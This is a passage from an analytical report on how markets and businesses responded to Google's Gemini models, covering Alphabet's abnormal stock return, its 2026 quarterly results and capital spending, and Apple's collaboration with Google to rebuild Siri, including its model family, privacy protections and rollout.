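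abnormal return = *R*(share) − *R*(market)

Alphabet's class C shares rose 3.74% on 20 February, from $303.56 to $314.90. The $314.90 is calculated from The Motley Fool's figures for the next trading day, when the shares fell $3.54 to $311.36. The S&P 500 rose 0.69%, or 47.62 points, to 6,909.51, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 2/20/2026* (2026). Alphabet's abnormal return, measured against the index, was therefore about 3.0 percentage points.

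The choice of market index makes little difference. A more careful version multiplies the market's return by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Google Finance (2026) listed Alphabet's beta as 1.21 in September, so a 1% rise in the market would typically go with a 1.21% rise in Alphabet's share price.

| Comparison | Expected return | Abnormal return |
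|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.69% | 3.04 points |
| S&P 500, adjusted for beta | 0.84% | 2.90 points |
| Nasdaq composite, which has more technology shares | 0.90% | 2.84 points |

The gain was large but not extraordinary. Alphabet's class A shares had an annualized volatility of 24.34% over the previous 90 days, according to AlphaQuery's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* (2026). Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation of about 1.5%. The abnormal return was twice that. If returns followed a bell curve, a move at least this large, up or down, would happen on about one day in 20. The true frequency is probably somewhat lower, because the volatility figure includes the market's own movements. Estrada noted that the rise was Alphabet's largest in one day since 24 November.

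Estrada reported that Alphabet's shares rose 3% for the week and 4% on Friday, so they had lost about 1% over the three trading days ending with the launch on 19 February (1.03 / 1.04 ≈ 0.99). The S&P 500 gained 0.4% over those days, which makes Alphabet's abnormal return about −1.3 points. The index fell 0.3% on launch day, according to the Associated Press report for that day, so Alphabet would have had a small positive abnormal return if its share price had not changed. A large gain that day is unlikely, because the shares would have had to lose even more over the previous two days.

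Alphabet's abnormal return for the whole week was about 1.9 percentage points. The standard deviation for four trading days is about 3%, so this was an ordinary week. Estrada's percentages are rounded, and the weekly results could be off by about half a point, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

The gain also didn't last. Alphabet's class A shares closed at $295.77 on 2 April, below their price before the rise, and at $341.68 on 17 April, according to Stock Alarm (2026). Google was tied for first on the Intelligence Index throughout that time.

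### Why a clean figure would not isolate the model

Even without the court ruling and the agreement with Sea, the abnormal return would not measure the value of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a share price responds only to news that investors did not expect. If investors had thought there was an 80% chance of a new model worth $100 billion to Alphabet, the price would already have included $80 billion, and the release would have added only $20 billion. Google had updated Deep Think a week before the release and published a higher ARC-AGI-2 score than the one it announced for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so attentive investors could have guessed that a better standard model was coming.

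The shares may also have been recovering from their 12% fall. Some investors will buy after a fall like that because the price looks low, and they may pick a day with good news to do it. Comparing Alphabet with the market doesn't remove this effect, because Alphabet had fallen further than the market.

The amount of money involved is another reason for doubt. An abnormal return of 3% was worth about $110 billion. Alphabet's shares then traded at about 29 times annual earnings, so at that ratio the model would have had to add about $3.8 billion to annual profit. That would be a lot for an update released three months after the previous model and sold at the same price. Investors could instead have valued the release as a sign of how fast Google would improve its later models. But then the share price would reflect their opinion of Google's whole research programme, and it would be impossible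 to work out how much was due to this release.

### Alphabet's results since Gemini 3

The business results cover a longer period than the share price record. Alphabet (2025) reports the figures for the quarter before Gemini 3, and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) covers the quarter of its release. The later figures come from Alphabet (2026), Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth rates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

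| Quarter | Revenue | Growth in search advertising | Cloud revenue | Gemini app users per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $102.3 billion (+16%) | At least 10% | $15.2 billion (+34%) | 650 million |
| October–December 2025 | $113.8 billion (+18%) | 17% | $17.7 billion (+48%) | 750 million |
| January–March 2026 | $109.9 billion (+22%) | 19% | $20.0 billion (+63%) | – |
| April–June 2026 | $119.8 billion (+24%) | 17% | $24.8 billion (+82%) | 950 million |
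| July–September 2026 | $127.6 billion (+25%) | 12% | $30.7 billion (+103%) | 1 billion |

Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells software to other organizations, became the main source of Alphabet's revenue growth. In the last quarter of 2025, it contributed about a third of that growth and search advertising about half. By the third quarter of 2026, Cloud contributed about 60% and search about a quarter. Cloud's operating income had also risen to 36% of its revenue, from 17.5% at the end of 2024.

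Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the third quarter of 2026, to $26.5 billion, mainly because the company recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. The fall had little to do with Gemini. Operating income, which excludes gains and losses on those shares, rose 30% to $40.6 billion.

### How much of the growth came from Gemini

The number of Gemini app users is the easiest figure to trace to Gemini, but it is a poor guide to revenue because many people use the app for free. Google's agreement with the Indian company Reliance Jio offered an 18-month free trial to more than 500 million consumers. Pichai said on the February call that each user had become much more active since Gemini 3. Better models probably helped, but the number of users didn't follow the rankings closely. The app gained about 100 million users a quarter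 between October 2025 and July 2026, including the months after Google lost its share of first place to GPT-5.5.

Some Cloud revenue also comes from Gemini. By February Google had sold more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for companies, and customers were sending or receiving more than 10 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, up from 7 billion the previous quarter. At $2 per million tokens, the price of ordinary input to the Pro model, this usage would have brought in about $2.6 billion a quarter, or 15% of Cloud revenue. The estimate is rough because output, stored input and smaller models have different prices, but it suggests that direct use of Gemini was a substantial business, though far from all of Cloud.

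Alphabet reported that revenue from products built on its generative models had grown nearly 400% in a year, to almost five times its earlier level. The figure includes its image, video, speech and music models. Alphabet did not give the amount in dollars, and the growth rate alone doesn't show how large the revenue is.

Much of the remaining Cloud growth came from customers who rented Google's computers, which they can use without Gemini. Alphabet said its chips served "the leading frontier AI labs", meaning companies that compete with Gemini, so Cloud revenue can rise when a competitor's model succeeds. Cloud also includes security services, data analysis and Google's office software. In its 2026 reports, Alphabet named AI infrastructure and AI software as the main reasons for growth but didn't publish the revenue from each.

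Gemini's contribution to search is hard to measure because it is part of the product. Google uses Gemini models to work out what people are searching for and which advertisements to show them. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on the February call that this made it possible to sell advertisements on longer and more complicated searches. But Google had been adding Gemini models to its advertising system almost every month for two years, so Gemini 3 alone isn't responsible for the benefit. Gemini 3 also reached AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, only in late January 2026, so it can't have contributed through them to the 17% growth in the quarter that ended in December.

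No part of these results can be traced to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Alphabet doesn't report revenue by model. Google released the model about halfway through the first quarter of 2026. Search and Cloud both grew faster in that quarter than in the one before, but their growth had already been speeding up.

### Whether the spending will pay

Optimistic investors argue that Gemini strengthens all of Alphabet. Google can develop a model once and use it in search, advertising, Cloud, YouTube and Android, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to win customers for newer products. Google also designs its own chips, and said it had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% per unit during 2025. In *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears*, Christopher Ballard of Check Capital Management answered critics who thought chatbots would replace search by pointing to its 17% growth. These investors think heavy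 spending makes sense because demand is greater than Google can supply. Pichai said in February that he expected the shortage of computing capacity to last all year.

The pessimistic argument is that spending has grown faster than the money it brings in. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to $195–205 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, so its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was −$9.1 billion, down from $24.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

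Operating income can rise while cash falls because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Alphabet buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it pays the full amount at once but deducts only $10 billion from operating income in each of those years. This yearly charge, called depreciation, grew 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion.

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October, the same day that Gemini 4 Carbon put Google back in first place on the Intelligence Index. The next day its class A shares fell 12.64%, to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). That left them about 10% below their price on 20 February, although Google had a far better model than it had in February. The one-day fall was more than four times as large as the abnormal return that investor sites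 had credited to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Search was the main disappointment. Its revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, even though the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) uses Alphabet's quarterly filing to attribute the slowdown to slower growth in ad clicks. Clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, which together give 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Over the first nine months of the year, clicks had risen 11% and the price per click also 4%.

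Gemini may be part of the cause. Alphabet acknowledged on its October call that AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, currently earns less per search than traditional search, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Someone who asks for the best running shoes for flat feet and gets a full answer has less reason to click on an advertisement. A better model could increase searches but still slow the growth of Google's largest business. Google didn't say how large the effect was, and it also blamed exchange rates for some of the weakness.

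Analysts read the same results differently. Dan Ives called them "the Cloud print we have been waiting for" and thought the Cloud results mattered more than search. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, agreed that Cloud had done well but wrote, "The problem is everything else." The independent analyst Luke Lango thought Alphabet could find customers for its expansion but had trouble paying for it.

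Lango's description fits the figures best. Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year and its profit margin had widened, which would be hard to explain if customers didn't want the product. Alphabet also had $567.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come. But according to Rijo, it had promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things over the coming years. The gap between the two sums shows how much Alphabet depends on revenue that customers haven't yet promised. It isn't a forecast of losses, because the sums cover different periods and parts of the business, and search advertising will pay for some of the purchases.

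Current profits are also weak evidence of whether the newest spending will be profitable. Cloud earned $11.1 billion of operating income in the third quarter, but most of the equipment it used dates from earlier periods, when Alphabet was spending much less. The company told investors that capital expenditure would rise significantly again in 2027, and Gerut put the expected total at $300 billion.

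## Apple's choice of Gemini for Siri

Apple and Google announced on 12 January 2026 that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own AI models, including those behind Siri. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro five weeks later, so that model's scores can't explain the decision. The agreement still matters to the race because Apple had compared several suppliers and had a lot to lose from a poor choice.

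### How Apple came to choose Google

In June 2024 Apple promised a version of Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails, interpret what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. It postponed these features in March 2025. Apple was already using Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to sell devices, and Information Age reported that the delays had frustrated users.

Apple had announced a link between Siri and ChatGPT at the same 2024 event, according to *Apple's New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* (2026). Users could let Siri pass a question to OpenAI's chatbot. This helped with general knowledge, but a chatbot that receives a single question can't search the phone for a hotel booking.

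Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Apple had held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about models that could run on Apple's servers, and that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year. In early November, it reported that Apple was close to an agreement with Google for a custom version of Gemini. According to Bloomberg, Apple thought Anthropic's model was better but decided that Google's offer made more financial sense.

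The timing suggests that public rankings were not decisive. When Bloomberg reported the planned agreement, Gemini 3 Pro was still about two weeks from release, and Google ranked ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. Google still trailed OpenAI on the index in January, when Apple and Google confirmed the agreement. However, Apple may have tested unreleased models, so its engineers could have known more than the public.

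Apple needed a supplier that would adapt its technology to Apple's devices and servers for several years at an acceptable price. A company with a slightly better chatbot could easily have been a worse choice, so Apple's statement that Google offered "the most capable foundation" for its models does not amount to a claim that Gemini was the best model.

### The announced terms and the reported ones

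Apple and Google described a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published by Google. Under the collaboration, the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence and Siri, will build on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. The companies promised a more personalized Siri in 2026 and said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing private requests on servers.

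The statement gives no price, model size or end date, and it doesn't say that Google is Apple's only supplier. Bloomberg's November report, which cited unnamed sources, gave the best-known figures of about $1 billion a year for the fee and 1.2 trillion parameters for the model. The same report put Apple's existing server model at 150 billion parameters, so the new one would be eight times as large.

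Apple's technical description from June 2026 gives parameter counts for its two on-device models but not for its server models. The figure of 1.2 trillion could be right for the largest server model, or the plan could have changed after November.

A fee of $1 billion would be small for both companies:

- Google Cloud's revenue was running at $70.8 billion a year in late 2025. The fee would be about 1.4% of that.
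- Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for its 2026 fiscal year. The fee would be about 0.2% of that, or roughly 18 hours of sales.
- Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in the US antitrust case over Google's search business. That is twenty times the reported fee for Gemini.

The reported figure may not cover everything Apple pays. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run one of its models in Google's data centres, and InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the financial terms or computing capacity. Renting servers for millions of users could cost much more than licensing the technology.

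### The five models behind Siri

Apple calls the new assistant Siri AI. It relies on a family of five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
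| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | General server requests, including most Siri questions |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and agentic tasks |

AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion. If each parameter took up half a byte after compression, the full model would need about 10 GB, nearly all the memory of a phone with 12 GB. Apple therefore keeps the model in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into working memory, which would take up to about 2 GB at the same compression.

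A mixture-of-experts model such as Gemini 3 Pro chooses new experts for each token, but flash storage is too slow to load them that often. Apple's model chooses a set of experts when it processes the prompt and changes the set only occasionally while it generates its answer. Apple's researchers developed this technique, so Google's contribution did not replace Apple's own work on phones.

### How a request travels from phone to server

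Suppose someone asks Siri for a hotel's confirmation number and the best way to get there from the airport. Apple's documents suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Software on the phone, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, uses the phone's search index to find the hotel's email. The index stays on the device.
2. If the request needs a larger model, the phone encrypts it and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, presumably with the relevant part of the email. The phone trusts only servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved.
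3. AFM 3 Cloud handles the request on one of Apple's own servers. A task with many steps or difficult reasoning may go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro in a Google data centre.
4. The server encrypts the answer, returns it to the phone and keeps no copy of the request.

Siri depends heavily on servers. In a review quoted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica found that most requests fail without an internet connection and identified AFM 3 Cloud as the main model behind Siri. Most Siri questions therefore probably never reach a Google computer.

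### What Google can see

Google has no access to requests that stay on Apple's devices or go to Apple's own servers. Requests to AFM 3 Cloud Pro are harder to protect from Google, because Google owns the building and the machines it runs on. Whoever physically controls a server can normally find a way to read its memory.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements meant to prevent this, the same ones it applies in its own data centres:

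- **Stateless computation:** the server uses personal data only to answer the request, then deletes it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical barriers protect the data, so users don't have to rely on a company's promise.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
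- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers really run it.

In Google's data centres, the processors isolate and encrypt the memory that holds a request, so the machine's owner can't simply read it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered server. For the most sensitive components, security chips or systems from at least two independent suppliers have to verify the software, so a dishonest or hacked supplier couldn't approve a false version alone.

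If all this works, Google can't read a Siri request or the answer to it. Google can presumably still see how many machines Apple uses and how busy they are, since it has to supply them with power and network connections. Apple also says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or their interactions with its products, so a person's questions to Siri shouldn't help Google improve Gemini.

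These protections are strong in design, but they are new. Isolated memory can still leak information indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes, so Apple adds its own defences. Apple also said in June that the Google servers would get the full set of protections only gradually over the summer. The best reason for confidence is Apple's promise to publish the software and let outside researchers inspect working servers, though a flaw could still go unnoticed for some time.

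### How Siri can use Gemini without being Gemini

In the Gemini app, Google runs the model, writes its instructions and manages the user's account. Siri uses models with Apple's names, instructions and safety rules, and works with the phone's search index and apps. The two products can therefore share some technology and still give different answers to the same question.

How much technology Apple's models share with Gemini is less clear. The January statement says that Apple's models will build on Gemini. In June, Apple used the vaguer phrase "the technologies behind its Gemini family of models", and NVIDIA described the models as jointly built by Apple and Google. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says that the server models are not Gemini models, and that Apple trained them with its own data and then refined them with data from Google's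 frontier models.

That account resembles distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. For example, Gemini could solve a million scheduling problems and explain each solution, and Apple could train a smaller model on the explanations. The smaller model would learn some of Gemini's methods without containing any of its parameters.

Apple's technical description fits this account reasonably well. AFM 3 Cloud uses an improved version of an architecture that Apple introduced in 2025, so it can't simply be Gemini under another name. Apple gives no comparable description of AFM 3 Cloud Pro's architecture, which could be closer to Google's design. But Apple also says that all five models began from a "common initial foundation", and doesn't say who built it.

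The January statement and Apple's technical descriptions don't name a version of Gemini. Google might have contributed Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro or a model it never released. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro was involved, its benchmark scores would not carry over to Siri, because a model trained on another model's answers is usually less capable than the original.

Apple's own test results don't fill this gap. Its human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the older model on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. The small on-device model improved less, with graders preferring the new version on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. On text, graders' overall satisfaction was about 10% higher with AFM 3 Cloud Pro than with AFM 3 Cloud.

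These are large gains over a weak starting point. Google's help may explain much of the improvement, but Apple also increased its training and changed the models' design. Because Apple compared its models only with one another, the results can't show whether Siri is as capable as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude.

### What the agreement meant for Google, Apple and OpenAI

Google probably benefited most through its reputation. Apple is a demanding customer that had spent years trying to build its own models, and it publicly praised Google's technology.

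The collaboration also gave Google's cloud business a customer with strict requirements to cite when selling to organisations with similar needs, such as a hospital that wants to analyse patient records without letting its cloud provider read them. InfoQ reported that Google announced new servers for confidential AI work alongside the collaboration with Apple.

The agreement gives Google far fewer of the usual benefits of a popular product. Siri's users don't need a Google account to ask a question, Google gets no conversations to learn from, and Apple decides what appears on the screen. Google could even lose some search advertising revenue if people ask Siri questions they would otherwise have typed into Google.

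Apple kept control of the software, the interface and most of the servers, with Google Cloud supplementing its own data centres. Since users see only Siri, Apple could change supplier later without users having to learn a new product. For now, it depends on a competitor whose Android phones offer Gemini directly, and Google could reserve its best features for Android.

Although OpenAI lost the chance to supply the technology inside Siri, ChatGPT remains available as an optional Siri extension, according to Cunningham, and people can still install OpenAI's own app. The greater danger for OpenAI is that a good free assistant at the press of a button makes that app less necessary. After using a test version for a month, Viticci (2026) predicted in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that Siri's new chatbot abilities would be a serious threat to OpenAI.

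### From the spring delay to the September release

Bloomberg had reported that Apple was aiming to release the new Siri in spring 2026. In February it reported that testing problems could push some features back to May or September. Apple and Google had promised only "this year" in their joint statement, so Apple missed only the target Bloomberg had reported.

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June at its annual conference for developers, who could start testing it that day. Apple (2026) showed the assistant finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, and adding a recipe to a user's notes after a conversation about a potluck dinner. Apple also introduced a separate Siri app that stores past conversations. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) observed that Apple was delivering what it had promised in 2024, while its rivals had moved on to agents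 that could complete whole work tasks.

Siri AI reached the public on 14 September with iOS 27, the new iPhone software, and the matching releases for Apple's other devices. Apple still labelled it a beta, a version that is available to users but not yet finished. Several limits applied:

- **Device:** Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 or later, or a Mac or iPad with at least an M1 chip (the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip and the MacBook Neo also qualify). The new voices and improved dictation need more powerful hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro.
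- **Language:** it worked only in English at first. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October, and promised four more languages by the end of the year, as Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Adds Languages*, reported.
- **Region:** it is not available in China, where Apple is working through regulatory requirements. In the EU it works on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches.
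- **Amount of use:** some features that depend on large server models have daily limits. Most paid plans for iCloud+, Apple's online storage service, raise them, according to 9to5Mac.

The delay in the EU comes from a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that it would have to let any AI assistant read private data and control other apps as soon as Siri could. It offered to build an intermediary, introduced gradually over 18 months, that would give competitors safer access. Apple says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

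Apple has a reasonable security argument, since attackers can trick an assistant into stealing passwords or changing files. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome. With equal access, an iPhone owner in Paris could replace Siri with ChatGPT or the Gemini app, and Google would then be competing on the iPhone against Siri, which it had helped to build.

### Early reviews and evidence of use

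Reviewers agreed that Siri had improved greatly but disagreed about how it compared with other assistants. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, who had barely used Siri for anything but timers and alarms, now used it repeatedly for complex requests. David Pogue, who ran 125 tests, called it a "life changer" and thought it could replace most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Cunningham thought it was hardly worth remarking on because it was so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI answers, though he considered that progress for Apple. PhoneArena said Siri was narrowing the gap with Gemini.

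Viticci's September review was more critical than his summer prediction. He found Siri's underlying models "subpar compared to the competition" and still preferred ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. But Siri won him over because it can act inside iPhone apps in ways that other companies' assistants can't.

These reviews are weak evidence about Gemini. Much of the praise is for Siri's access to messages, apps and the screen, which Apple provides. Viticci's main complaint is about reasoning, where Google's technology should have helped most. But most Siri questions go to AFM 3 Cloud, which Apple designed partly for speed, so the problem may lie more with Apple's choice of model than with Gemini.

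Some users objected to how much storage Apple's AI features used. The Mac developer Howard Oakley estimated that they took up between 10 and 30 GB on a Mac, most likely around 30 GB, which is nearly an eighth of the storage on a 256 GB model.

Little evidence yet shows how many people use Siri AI. Apple's revenue rose 12% in the quarter that ended on 26 September, but Siri AI had been out for only 12 days by then. New iPhones and higher prices also affected sales, so the figure doesn't measure demand for the assistant.

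Apple expects enough use of Siri AI to affect its costs. On the November earnings call, finance chief Kevan Parekh said the cost of running Siri AI on servers would count against the profits of Apple's services business (Six Colors, *He admit it!*, 2026). Apple will also treat the assistant as part of what a customer buys with a new device, and record some of the purchase price as revenue over the device's life. Both changes will affect Apple's profit margin.

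Apple brought Siri AI to more of the Safari browser in November test versions of its software, according to Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026).
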